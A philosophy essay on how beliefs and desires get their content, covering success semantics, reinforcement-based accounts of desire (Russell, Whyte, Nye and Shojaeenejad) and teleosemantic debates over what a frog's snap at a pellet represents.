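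The drawback is that this is no longer a theory of belief. Nanay argues that pragmatic representations are not beliefs, using a demonstration in which people throw a ball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then learn to compensate. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Nanay holds that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout this readjustment, so something other than a belief must be changing to correct their aim.

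He also accepts that these states represent very little. If Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant, the state that guides her hand represents where his face is, not who he is. Nanay presents his proposal as a return to Ramsey's chicken, but it seems to fit the chicken's pecking better than its caution. The caterpillar's position guides the beak's movement. Whether the chicken should peck at all depends on whether the caterpillar is poisonous, which seems more like something a belief would represent.

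Another difficulty is that many conditions make success more likely. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog that shoots its tongue at a particular spot in the right half of its view. The frog is more likely to catch a fly if the fly is somewhere in that half, and also if the fly is in the same hemisphere of the Earth as the frog. But these conditions are much too vague to be what the frog represents.

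He argues that even a wrong position can pass the test. Suppose there are a hundred spots where the fly might be. The frog's tongue hits the spot it aims at 80 per cent of the time, the spot next to it 10 per cent of the time, and one of the others the rest of the time. If the fly is equally likely to be at any of the hundred spots, the frog's chance of success is 10 per cent when the fly is at the neighbouring spot and about 1 per cent otherwise. The fly's being at the neighbouring spot therefore raises the chance of success, although the frog is aiming elsewhere.

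This result assumes that the fly could be anywhere. If there is usually a fly where the frog aims, the frog does worse on average when the fly is at the neighbouring spot than when it is not. Nanay could therefore avoid this case by taking account of how reliable the frog normally is, but the conditions would still be vague.

Choosing the condition that raises the chance of success the most would not solve the problem either. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is at the right spot and no gust of wind or falling leaf gets in the way than if the fly is only at the right spot. The condition that helps most would therefore include the absence of every obstacle, which Nanay had hoped to leave out.

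### Telling error from bad luck

Despite these problems, the method can help us interpret a simple system's failures. Suppose the chicken pushes a caterpillar towards its rival, and the rival doesn't get ill. If the caterpillar was harmless, the chicken was wrong about it. If the caterpillar was poisonous but rain washed it away before the rival could reach it, the chicken was right about it but had bad luck.

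We can tell these cases apart by asking what would have happened if the chicken had acted on the same belief with its other desire. With a harmless caterpillar and two healthy birds, cautiously leaving the caterpillar alone would also have failed, because the chicken would have missed a good meal. With a poisonous caterpillar in the rain, leaving it alone would have succeeded. An error tends to spoil every action based on the belief, while bad luck usually spoils only some of them. The test is imperfect, because the meddling farmer would spoil both actions.

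Whyte's strict version rules out bad luck of this kind. If true beliefs guarantee success, the chicken must have had a false belief about the rain, or at least about whether anything would get in its way. It seems better to give up the guarantee and say the chicken was unlucky, even though we then have to decide which circumstances count as obstacles.

The chicken can also get what it wants when it acts on a false belief, as Jay did when he stayed at home and Sally had flu. This happens if the caterpillar is harmless but the rival has an upset stomach.

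The test does not help with the thermostat, which has only one goal and one way of pursuing it. When its furnace is broken, we can't tell whether the thermostat had a false belief about the furnace or had a true belief about the room and failed by bad luck, because it has no second action to compare.

We could separate the chicken's errors from bad luck only because we knew what it wanted. If we reverse its desires, the belief we attribute to it reverses too, as with the creature at the two dishes. Suppose the chicken wants to eat only caterpillars that will make it ill, and wants its rival to have a wholesome meal. The same two actions then succeed when the caterpillar is harmless and both birds have sound stomachs. The state we took for a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous now looks like a belief that it is harmless.

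Whyte thought we could work out what some desires are for without first knowing any beliefs, but Dokic and Engel deny that desires can be explained independently of beliefs. Until we know what the chicken wants, we cannot use the success of its actions to find out what it believes or whether it has made a mistake.

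## The cherry eater: working out a desire without first assuming beliefs

We can find out what an animal wants, without first deciding what it believes, by seeing what makes it stop. Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), describes a hungry animal that is restless, sniffs about, goes to places where there is often food, eats, and then perhaps lies down and sleeps. He calls a series of movements like this a behaviour-cycle. It tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle, normally with a quiet period, is the cycle's purpose, and the animal desires that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts.

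The animal need not have the result in mind. Russell thought that a bird building its first nest could not foresee the young it will raise there. In his view, desire starts with some discomfort, which keeps an animal moving until the discomfort ends. People also have beliefs about what they want, but these can be false, because only experience can show what will end a discomfort. Russell imagines a jilted man who decides that he wants to travel round the world. He finds travel disappointing until he hears that someone has jilted the woman in turn. The tropical islands then delight him, because his original desire was for revenge.

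If Russell's definition works, we can work out what a creature wants without first assuming what it believes. Suppose the creature at the two dishes eats from the bitter dish and keeps searching, then eats from the sweet dish and settles down. By this definition, it wanted sweet food, whatever it believed about the dishes.

### Sour milk and a punch in the stomach

A desire can end without the agent getting what it wanted. Chandler points out that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end a burning ambition. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, a man wants an apple but loses his appetite when somebody punches him in the stomach, and Russell's theory seems to imply that he wanted the punch.

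Russell should perhaps have anticipated this objection, since Griffin (2015) shows in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that Russell had used almost the same argument against William James eight years earlier. James had held, roughly, that an idea of a dog counts as knowledge if it leads to experiences of the dog. Russell replied with the example of a man who sets out to look for his dog in the next street, falls into a coal cellar on the way, and finds that the dog has fallen in too. The man found the dog without having known where it was. If the dog is not in the cellar, the example works against Russell's own theory, because the fall still ends the search.

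Russell could say that the punch and the fall were accidents that interrupted a cycle. Griffin answers that we cannot tell an interrupted cycle from a completed one unless we already know what the cycle was for. Suppose a man goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple. Until the last moment, he moves just as he would if he had wanted an apple all along. To check how such cycles usually end, we would first have to decide which ones count as looking for a banana. Judging by the usual ending would also imply that a police force that rarely catches anyone wants criminals to escape, much as the weak chess player seemed to want to lose.

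Russell mentions in passing a better clue, which is whether the animal tends to repeat the experience. An animal that falls off a cliff may struggle until it hits the ground and then lie still, which looks like a completed cycle. But nobody thinks it wanted to fall, partly because an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it.

### Whyte's repair

In 1991 Jamie Whyte made this kind of clue part of the definition. In Chandler's reconstruction, a desire is for a certain outcome if two conditions hold:

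1. The desire causes an action, the action brings about the outcome, and the outcome makes the desire go away.
2. The desire's going away in this manner makes it more likely to cause the same action in future.

The second effect is reinforcement. If you go to the fridge because you want chocolate and find some, you are more likely to go there the next time you want chocolate. Drinking sour milk may end your hunger, but it won't make you look for sour milk the next time you are hungry. Neither condition refers to beliefs. Whyte applied them only to what he called basic desires, such as a desire for cherries.

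According to Shojaeenejad, the reinforcement never has to happen. A desire is for food if food would end it in a way that would strengthen the behavior the agent had used to get it. So the person Ludwig imagined, who came into existence five minutes ago, can want a drink before she has ever had one. Whyte also argued that if someone drinks a cup of tea and still wants tea, the tea fulfilled one desire and the remaining desire is a different one.

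Griffin gives two examples of people who get what they want and do not repeat what they did. He uses them against Russell's remark about the falling animal, but they also apply to Whyte's account. A mountaineer who wants to be the first to climb a certain peak cannot do it twice, though Whyte need not count that desire as basic. The other example is more awkward for Whyte. A castaway driven by hunger eats his companion. He gets the food he wanted, but horror may stop him from ever doing the same again, however hungry he is.

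Sometimes the wrong thing both ends a desire and reinforces the action. A hungry smoker might find that a cigarette takes away her appetite, and from then on light one whenever she is hungry. By Whyte's two conditions, her hunger was a desire for a cigarette. Whyte could reply that the cigarette rewarded a different desire, the desire to stop feeling hungry. Shojaeenejad says something similar about a man who puts himself off his food late at night by watching disgusting videos. But then we need to know which desire was rewarded, and we cannot work that out from the two conditions.

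### The handbag and the imitation cherries

Whyte himself raised two problems. Suppose a woman called Prema wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. She now has what she wanted, but she doesn't know it. So she keeps looking for cherries, and she becomes no more likely to repeat anything she did to get them, such as walking up to that person.

Suppose Prema wants to eat real cherries because she believes they are healthier than imitation ones, but she cannot taste the difference. A trader sells her imitations. She eats them, the desire goes away, and she is more likely to buy from him again. Whyte's conditions imply that she got what she wanted. But we would say that the trader cheated her, and that she failed to get what she wanted because she had a false belief about what he was selling. A theory that cannot account for this fails to distinguish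 success from failure in just the sort of case where we need that distinction.

Whyte answered that a basic desire is for whatever would end it and reinforce the action under normal conditions. He proposed that the outcome must go on doing both however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, Prema would notice the cherries in her handbag and would not be content with the imitations. He saw that it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which a desire goes away exactly when the agent gets what she wants. Defining them as the usual conditions would also fail, because it would make Prema's mistake normal if every cherry on sale in her town were an imitation.

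The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is still circular, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what that person wants.

In *Success Semantics, Reinforcing Satisfaction, and Sensory Inclinations* (Dialogue, 2024), Howard Nye and Meysam Shojaeenejad agree that there is a circle but think it is less obvious than Hattiangadi suggests, because an improvement might simply be an ability to tell more things apart, which we can describe without mentioning desires. But if Prema could see subatomic particles, we would learn little from her reaction to a cherry about what she wants now. The improvements that matter are those that would let her tell real cherries from imitations, or a bag with cherries in it from one without. We can pick these out only because we already know that she wants cherries.

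Sharper senses might also change what she wants. Prema may now be happy with cherries of widely varying acidity, but with a finer palate she might accept only a narrow range. Whyte's definition would then exclude cherries that she wants today. To rule out improvements that change her desire, we would already have to know what she desires.

Better perception cannot help with another case. Shojaeenejad imagines an agent who wants to eat cherries and is paralysed while an outside force puts them in her mouth, works her jaws and makes her swallow. She has eaten cherries but has done nothing that they could reinforce.

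### From cherries to great-grandchildren

Whyte never expected reinforcement to explain every desire. Some people want their distant descendants to prosper, or want to be cremated. These desires are fulfilled only after the person has died, so fulfilling them can't make the person stop wanting. Whyte planned to explain such desires in three stages, which we can follow by imagining that Prema has a handful of cherry stones and some land.

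1. Reinforcement shows that one of her desires is for cherries to eat.
2. This desire combines with a belief and makes her plant a stone in her garden. The belief is true in whatever circumstances planting gets her cherries, so it is a belief that the stone will grow into a tree that bears them.
3. The same belief combines with another desire and makes her plant an orchard on the family's land. If the belief is true, the orchard will give her great-grandchildren cherries, so this is what the second desire is for.

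Stage two uses the success theory of belief from the example of Ramsey's chicken. Stage three reverses that theory, so that a desire is for whatever would result from acting on it if the beliefs behind the action were true.

Chandler objects that the plan cannot get from the second stage to the third. On Whyte's account of belief, a true belief guarantees the fulfilment of any desire it might combine with. To apply this account, we need to know what all those desires are for, but after the first stage we know this only for the basic ones. We therefore can't yet say what a belief is if it also combines with other desires, and if it doesn't, we can't use it to work out what those desires are for.

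If Prema plants a cherry stone in her garden, she will get cherries as long as the tree bears fruit within her lifetime, even if it dies soon after she does. If we consider only her own appetite, we should say she believes that the tree will bear fruit for some years. But that belief could be true even if her great-grandchildren got no cherries. To show that she believes the trees will last a century, we would have to count her orchard as a failure if they did not, and that assumes we know whom she planted it for.

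Chandler also makes the smaller objection that, even if we knew her beliefs, their truth would guarantee many results besides the one she cares about. For example, an orchard in fruit will also feed the local starlings, and stage three gives us no reason to exclude feeding them from what she desires.

Working out the belief and the second desire together would not save the plan, because more than one pair would lead Prema to plant the orchard. She may believe that the trees will last thirty years and want her children to have cherries, or believe that they will last a century and want her great-grandchildren to have them.

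### Starting with a taste

Nye and Shojaeenejad think that Whyte started with the wrong desires. Whether a desire for cherries goes away depends on whether Prema thinks she has some. In the handbag case, she has cherries but doesn't believe she does, so the desire persists. With the imitations, it goes away because she wrongly believes she has cherries. A desire whose effects depend on beliefs is an unsuitable starting point if we want to avoid assuming any.

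They start with what they call sensory inclinations, the urges, likes and dislikes that go with itches, hunger, thirst, pleasure and pain. A sensory inclination is for an internal state of the agent, such as experiencing a cherry-like taste. They count a state of an agent as a sensory inclination for an internal state E if E would make that state go away in a way that would reinforce the agent's disposition, when the inclination is next active, to do what she did to bring about E.

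This is Whyte's original test, applied to a smaller group of desires and without any mention of normal conditions. Imitation cherries that taste like cherries do provide a cherry-like taste, so there is no deception that the theory fails to account for. Cherries in a handbag provide no taste until she eats them. An infant or a vole can have the inclination without any thoughts about what it is experiencing. An adult can even be wrong about her own inclination. She may think she craves only genuine cherries, then find that imitations end the craving just as well, which is the kind of discovery Russell had in mind.

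Someone might also produce a taste by stimulating the agent's brain directly, without her doing anything. Shojaeenejad replies in his thesis that the taste still tends to reinforce whatever causes it. If pressing a button had caused the stimulation, she would have become more likely to press it.

The rats kept working for sugar solution after it had made them ill, until they tasted it again. Drinking it would no longer have rewarded their work, so the formula also supports the view that they wanted a pleasant taste and were wrong about where to get one.

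But the formula may not single out one internal state. When Prema drinks cherry juice, receptors on her tongue respond, a signal travels to her brain, she experiences the taste, and some further change in her brain strengthens the habit. Each of these events helps to end the inclination and reinforce what she did, so each has some claim to be the inclination's object. They usually occur together, so the choice between them makes no difference, but it would matter if a drug produced the last change without the taste. We would then have to decide whether the drug gives her what she wanted or tricks her, as the imitation cherries did. The authors take the object to be the taste, which is the natural choice, but it is hard to see what in the formula requires it.

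### Up from the taste to the supermarket

Nye and Shojaeenejad start with sensory inclinations and build up in levels. Level 1 representations are the perceptions or simple beliefs that combine with sensory inclinations to guide action. Their content is whatever would have to be true for that action to fulfil the inclinations. Level 2 motivations are for whatever would result from acting on them if the level 1 representations were true. These motivations then help determine the content of level 2 representations, and so on.

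Shojaeenejad's thesis calls the starting points "immediate desires" and gives the example of someone with an inclination for a cherry-like taste. One of her inner states combines with this inclination to make her open the fridge and drink some juice. Drinking the juice will give her the taste if there is cherry-tasting juice in the fridge, so the state represents that there is. Another state leads her to pick out bottles with a certain look, and it represents that this brand tastes of cherries.

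Later the fridge is empty. Another state combines with her beliefs that there is no cherry-tasting juice in the fridge and that this brand tastes of cherries, and makes her fetch a bottle and put it there. If those beliefs are true, the fridge will then contain cherry-tasting juice. This is therefore what she wants, and it is a fact about her kitchen, not about her own sensations. Once we have identified this desire, we can identify a belief that the supermarket stocks the brand, since that is what would make her trip there succeed.

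She can also be wrong about whether she has got what she wants. If the bottle contains something else, her desire may still go away when she closes the fridge door, and she may buy the same brand next time, even though there is no cherry-tasting juice in the fridge. This kind of mistake was a problem in the case of the imitation cherries, but it isn't one here, because we don't use reinforcement to determine what this desire is for.

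The levels partly answer Chandler. Whyte needed to know every desire that a belief could combine with. Shojaeenejad defines a level 1 belief using only immediate desires, and a level 2 belief using only desires on the first two levels. Each definition uses only desires that have already been worked out, so the circularity does not return.

A drawback of this method is that a belief may have too little content when we first identify it. Prema's orchard is a hard case. No taste of hers can depend on what happens to the trees after her death, so her sensory inclinations cannot show that she believes the trees will outlive her. If the belief belongs to a higher level, we must already have identified a desire whose fulfilment depends on how long the trees live. Her desire to feed her great-grandchildren would do, but that is the one we are trying to identify. We may be able to identify the belief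 another way, perhaps through a desire for something that lasts, such as a sound roof on the house. The method works in general only if we can work out every desire from beliefs that we can identify without it, and nothing guarantees this.

### How far the first level reaches

Although the account starts with an agent's own sensations, level 1 representations already concern her surroundings, because these determine whether an action will produce the sensation. She may represent that there is an object in front of her, that it looks like a cherry, that things which look like that taste like cherries, and that it is not too hard to bite. She can be wrong about any of these. She might be hallucinating, or the object might be a cherry tomato or a painted rock.

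These representations specify very little about what the object is. Nye and Shojaeenejad imagine someone removing the agent's brain, keeping it alive in a vat, and connecting it to a program that responds to its commands with the same sensations it would have had before. The agent's level 1 representations would then be about features of the program, and they would mostly be true, because they require only that something outside her links certain actions to certain tastes.

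On the first level, then, Prema cannot want genuine cherries as opposed to perfect imitations. The authors say that she would first need to represent what causes her experiences, and whether similar experiences have similar causes. They have shown that the desire for genuine cherries was a bad place to start, but they leave for another occasion how she could come to represent these things. This is a large omission, because that desire was one of the two cases that caused problems for Whyte.

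Sensations may also have content. A pain in the arm arguably represents damage there, in which case the account begins with something that already represents the world. Nye and Shojaeenejad suggest that this content might be explained by a separate theory, for example one based on what normally causes the sensation, or by their own. On their own theory, the pain makes the agent clutch her arm, which will relieve the pain if the damage is in the arm and clutching helps, but not if the pain comes from somewhere else. On this second approach, the inclination and the representation depend on each other, but reinforcement still independently determines whether the agent has got what she was inclined towards.

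### Systems that do not learn or do not feel

All the levels depend on reinforcement, so a system that cannot learn from reward has none of the sensory inclinations from which the account builds beliefs. This rules out an ordinary thermostat. Warmth makes it turn the heat off, but doesn't make it more likely to turn the heat on the next time it is cold. A wasp that only followed fixed routines would be ruled out for the same reason.

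That may be the right result for thermostats, but it is less convincing when applied to some people. Suppose a patient has a brain injury that prevents rewards from changing what she does. When she is thirsty, she reaches for a glass of water and drinks. It seems plain that she wanted the water, although drinking it will not affect what she does next time. A healthy man who always goes to the same tap when he is thirsty raises a similar problem, because he cannot become more likely to go there. A defender could count the water as reinforcement because it keeps his habit from fading, but this reply does not work for the patient.

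Feeling seems less essential than learning. Nye and Shojaeenejad's examples are all sensations, but their formula refers only to an internal state, and Shojaeenejad says in the thesis that an immediate desire need not be for an experience. It does have to be for a state of the agent itself, because whatever does the reinforcing must detect that state directly, not through an outward sign that could be wrong.

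He applies this to a thermostat that also buys its own fuel and may order more when the tank is a quarter full. An ordinary thermostat's state could equally be about the brightness of a lamp or the level of water in a tank, depending on what we connect it to. If the state had to serve several goals in combination with other states, only one interpretation might make sense of everything the device did. But those goals need a starting point. He thinks the simplest device we could not explain without beliefs and desires would have some goals that work as his formula describes. Each would end when the device reached it, and reaching it would reinforce what the device did to get there.

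Suppose a heating system tries different valves and comes to favour whichever ones have brought its sensor to 68 degrees. It meets the formula without feeling anything. Its first desire is for the sensor to read 68, not for the room to be warm. If someone holds a candle under the sensor until it reads 68, that desire is satisfied, even if the room is freezing. To call this a failure, we would have to show that the system also has a higher-level desire about the room, or judge the system by what the sensor is there to do.

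## The frog and the pellet: biological function as the standard of error

We can judge a heating sensor by the job it was installed to do. Nobody installed a frog's eyes, but they have a job too, and many philosophers think this gives us a standard for saying when a frog has made a mistake. Their usual example is a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet as it would at a fly. The pellet doesn't feed it. If the frog learns nothing from this and snaps at the next pellet too, we can't use reward to tell what it was after, but we can still ask what snapping did for its ancestors.

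### What excites a frog's eye

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog hunts by sight and seems to ignore things that keep still. It will starve among motionless food but leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

To find out what the eye sends to the brain, the experimenters laid each frog on a cork platform under a damp cloth, which keeps a frog still. They put an electrode into its optic nerve, or into the part of the brain where the nerve ends. The frog faced the inside of an aluminium bowl 14 inches across. Small magnets held objects to the inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet outside the bowl.

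They found four main groups of nerve fibres. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming light. The fourth group, the "convexity detectors", responds to small dark objects with curved outlines. One of these fibres may cover a patch of the scene about 7 degrees wide. It fires when a small dark object enters the patch, keeps firing if the object stops there, and responds more to jerky than to smooth movement. It does not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide that enters edge first.

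In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog's eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it stopped responding.

Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But the frogs in the experiment caught nothing, so the recordings alone do not show that these fibres control snapping.

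Experiments on toads connected cell responses more closely to hunting. The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of black card past toads. The toads hunted a strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignored the same strip when it moved broadside on. Certain cells in the toad's brain, known as T5.2 cells, are similarly selective. Collier notes in *Seeing Past Causes* that these cells respond to anything worm-shaped, so a piece of card can excite them as well as a worm can.

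### A standard that assumes no beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on the usual view, a thing's function is the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured things of its type. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so pumping is their function. An effect is not a function merely because it makes a thing persist. A man gripping an electrified pole may be unable to let go because of the current running through him, but conducting that current is not the function of his grip.

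A thing can also have a function it cannot perform. A pineal gland that cannot produce melatonin still has the function of producing it, which is why a doctor can call the gland faulty.

Suppose a certain state of the frog's brain makes it shoot out its tongue. Natural selection preserved this state because snapping fed the frog's ancestors often enough. Snapping fed them only when, roughly, there was something to eat where the tongue landed. The state is in error whenever it occurs without that condition, as when a pellet triggers it. We can say all this without assuming that the frog believes anything, so the state's biological function can serve as the standard of error.

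The standard does not depend on how often frogs succeed. Even if frogs missed nine times out of ten, their tongues would still be for catching food, as long as the successful snaps were what kept frogs alive. The standard also resolves the problem of moths that end up at lamps, because moths did not survive by reaching lamps, so reaching one does not count as success.

Many philosophers add that only fairly recent selection counts in determining a trait's function. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings, but a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with it. Saying that the frog's state is in error only describes the state, as when a doctor calls a gland faulty. It doesn't mean that the frog ought to have done something else.

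### A fly, food or a dark dot

Bergman lists the usual candidates for what the frog's state represents: a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. The state does not seem to represent gun pellets, even though stray pellets might reliably set it off.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan begins with the part of the animal that uses the signal. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates her method with dragonflies. Certain neurons fire when a small target crosses a dragonfly's view, and the insect darts after it, catching its prey about 95 per cent of the time. We find out what the signal represents by looking at past occasions when the muscles that use it did their job, and giving the least detailed explanation of why they succeeded.

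This explanation leaves out the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. The light causes the signal, but once the signal has occurred, the light does nothing more to help the muscles catch a mosquito. The explanation also leaves out background conditions such as gravity, but it has to mention the mosquito. For the frog, Millikan's method picks out a fly or, more generally, frog food.

Karen Neander begins instead with the part of the animal that produces the signal. As Collier explains Neander's theory, a simple perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. A fly's size, darkness and movement can make a cell in the frog's eye fire, but its food value cannot. On this view, the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing, and the toad's represents something with the shape and movement of a worm.

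The table shows when the frog's state would be in error on each answer, assuming that it occurs in every case.

| What sets off the state | Represents a fly | Represents frog food | Represents a small dark moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark edible beetle | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A dark fly full of poison | Correct | Error | Correct |
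| A dark pellet flying past | Error | Error | Correct |
| A pale edible fly with a shadow at its edge | Correct | Correct | Error |
| An electric current in the nerve, with nothing there | Error | Error | Error |

The table includes the pale fly because Lettvin and his colleagues found that objects lighter than their background got almost no response unless they cast a slight shadow at the edge.

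If Neander is right, the frog is not mistaken about the pellet. It still fails, because it gets no food, but like Ramsey's chicken when rain washed the poisonous caterpillar away, it is right about what is in front of it and has bad luck. The frog would then make errors mainly when something interferes with its vision.

*How Frogs See the World* suggests choosing the answer that fits the best scientific explanations of what the animal does. It argues that Millikan's answer fails this test because her answer leaves out the features of being small, dark and moving. But the test may not be decisive, since scientists explain more than one thing. Lettvin and his colleagues named each group of fibres after whatever excited it most, which fits Neander's answer, but they also wrote that a frog uses vision to get food and escape predators, which fits Millikan's.

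### Fodor's charge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly. A frog built to snap at flies would then have snapped at the same things and left as many offspring as one built to snap at small dark moving things. Fodor also suggested that the state might just as well represent "a fly or a pellet".

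Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, replies that Fodor looks for the state's function in its causes, but functions always depend on results. The state makes the frog behave in a way that suits flies and does not suit inedible dots. Artiga responds to the description "a fly or a pellet" by pointing out that we could equally well say "a fly or a flying pig". He agrees with Kim Sterelny that distinguishing natural properties from such artificial combinations is a general problem in philosophy, so it is unfair to demand that a theory of content solve it.

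Papineau is right to reply that two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. The fly's food value, not its darkness, nourished the frog. But its darkness helped set off the snap, and without a snap there would have been no meal. We can learn from the history what each property contributed, but not which contribution fixes the content.

The problem also arises among results. Artiga notes that the dragonfly's success depended on mosquitoes being nutritious, small enough and not poisonous. He objects to saying that the signal represents all of these at once, because no scientist says a dragonfly represents anything like "a small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito".

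Collier proposes changing Neander's theory so that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes it. The toad's state can then represent both a worm-like shape and food. Collier argues that these contents help to explain different things. The shape explains why the toad strikes, and the food value explains why striking has kept toads alive. This is sensible for the toad, but it means that whether a toad is wrong about a piece of card depends on what we are trying to explain.

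All the answers agree that the frog has failed if it swallows a pellet. They disagree about whether a false representation was to blame.

### Papineau on what desires are for

Papineau uses functions to say what desires are for. A desire has many results, some of them unintended. A desire for ice cream may lead to a stained shirt, but stained shirts are not why people have the desire. A desire's fulfilment condition is the result it has the function of producing.

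Learning can do the selecting as well as evolution, because it also preserves some states for their effects. Papineau imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park and isn't sure why. It might be for the flowers or for the quiet. He thinks the answer depends on which of these effects led her to keep the desire.

Once we know what the desires are for, we can work out the content of the beliefs as in success semantics. A belief has results only through the actions it helps to cause, so Papineau gives it the function of helping to fulfil whatever desires it combines with.

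True beliefs guarantee success only if the agent also reasons well from them. But good reasoning is normally defined as reasoning that leads from truths only to truths, so defining truth by success seems circular. Papineau answers that desires, beliefs and reasoning are parts of one system, each with its own function, like the heart and lungs. We can describe all these functions without using the word "true", and then define truth and good reasoning together. The theory can also account for some lapses, because when an agent draws the wrong conclusion from true beliefs, its reasoning mechanism has not performed its function.

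A harder case for Papineau is a belief that is useful because it is false. Natural selection may have made people inclined to believe that they won't be hurt in a coming fight, even when they probably will, so that they don't flinch. If a belief is true whenever it is supposed to occur, this one would be true even when the people who hold it are about to be wounded.

Papineau replies by distinguishing the normal function of beliefs, which is to get desires fulfilled, from special functions such as preventing flinching. His example is Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. If the belief draws Cuthbert into a fight and he is wounded, it has served its special function, but he has not got what he wanted. By the standard of its normal function, the belief was false. So in Papineau's theory, a biological success can be a failure for the person.

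Papineau also rejects two rival accounts of what fulfils a desire. If a desire is for whatever makes it go away, salted peanuts are a problem, because eating them makes people want more. Whyte holds that a desire is for whatever reinforces the action, but people can get what they want without coming to value the means. Papineau has often satisfied his desire for chocolate at the corner shop without ever coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake.

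The shop example is a weaker objection than the peanuts example. Whyte requires only that Papineau become more likely to go to the shop the next time he wants chocolate, and this can happen even if he has no interest in the shop itself. Papineau argues more convincingly that people can choose an action because they believe it will work, so they do not need reinforcement every time they succeed.

### Does the frog want anything?

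Papineau's account explains what a desire is for, but not whether the frog has one. He thinks people clearly have beliefs and desires because they can use new information to get what they want, for example by working out that a new shop round the corner will sell chocolate. He says insects have many fixed routines driven by their needs and can hardly adjust them to information. That seems to underestimate homing ants and honey bees, but it may describe a frog's snap well.

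In the frog, a single state seems both to respond to small, dark things moving nearby and to set off the tongue, much like the mechanism in Bennett's chameleon. In a note to his chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau suggests that distinct beliefs and distinct desires emerge only together. On this view, an animal has no separate desire for food until it has information that it could use for more than one purpose.

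If a well-fed frog ignored flies, that would show that hunger affects snapping, but hunger might only switch the reflex on and off, as a master switch does for a thermostat. The case for saying the frog has a desire would be stronger if hunger also made it return to places where it had seen flies before. Lettvin and his colleagues say that a frog remembers a moving thing only while the thing stays in view and nothing distracts the frog, so a hungry frog would have little memory of past flies to guide it.

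### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan calls states like the frog's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Such a state both describes how things are and directs what to do about it, without a separate belief and desire. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call signals where the food is and brings the chicks running.

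If we accept Millikan's account of its content, the frog's state has both a truth condition, that there is food at a certain spot, and a fulfilment condition, that the frog catches it. When a pellet triggers the snap, the state is false and the frog goes unfed. The frog can also fail when the state is true, because a real fly may dodge its tongue.

A lapse is much harder to attribute to the frog. Jay's habits could lead him to Sally's party even when his desire and belief gave him reason to stay away. The frog has no other part that might decide against snapping when the state that triggers it occurs. If that state occurs and the tongue stays still, the obvious explanation is a fault in the nerves or muscles.

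We therefore learn very little about the frog by calling it minimally rational. The closest it can come to minimal rationality is to have a state that usually causes movements that would feed it if food were in front of it. But we worked out what the state represents by asking when those movements had fed the frog's ancestors. So the frog is almost bound to meet the requirement if its body works and its surroundings resemble theirs. Meeting it is evidence that the frog is well built, but doesn't show that it has good sense.

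An animal can do more than this only when it can use the same information in different ways, as Carruthers's honey bee seems to. If the bee's goal and its information are separate, it could have both and still fly the wrong way.

### A frog without ancestors

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a frog physically identical to an ordinary one. It snaps at flies and pellets like any other frog. But it has no ancestors, so selection has not given its states any function, and on this theory it makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

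Philosophers usually tell the story about a person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the widespread intuition that such a duplicate would have thoughts as we do, and that any theory that denies this must be wrong.

Papineau considers replying that many philosophers already accept that two physically identical people can want different things. If people on another planet drank some other liquid that looked and tasted like water, they would arguably want that liquid. So perhaps it shouldn't surprise us that history matters too. Papineau admits that this isn't very persuasive, because people have independent reasons to accept the water example but no such reasons to deny that the duplicate has any thoughts. He also wonders whether people who imagine the duplicate unknowingly imagine that someone designed it, in which case its states would have functions after all.

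His main reply is that he wants to find out what beliefs and desires really are, not to define what people ordinarily mean by those words, and such a discovery can overturn some everyday judgements. Biologists talked about functions long before Darwin, but many now use the word to mean the effects that selection favoured. Our intuitions about content might change in the same way.

This reply works only if the theory agrees with everyday judgements in most ordinary cases, and Papineau argues that it must. People who want ice cream differ in the details of their brains and in what they believe, yet they tend to get ice cream if their beliefs are true. That would be an incredible coincidence unless selection or learning had shaped their states to produce this result. The duplicate is not a counterexample, because it exists only by coincidence.

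But someone watching the two frogs would expect the same movements from both and could not tell which was capable of error. Their histories may help explain how frogs came to snap at small dark things, but we can predict the next snap without knowing either history.

Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also objects to relying on the past, but on the grounds that theories which do so struggle to give states definite contents and still allow them to be wrong. One alternative is to look at how an animal corrects itself. If the duplicate frog spat out a few pellets and then began to ignore them, its later behaviour would be evidence that snapping at them had been a mistake. A frog that never learned would provide no such evidence, whether or not it had ancestors.

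### The frog's goal or nature's

Even if snapping has the function of getting food, it may not follow that the frog wants food. People often fail at a biological function without failing at anything they care about. Sex contributes to reproduction, but a couple who cannot have children may still get what they want from it.

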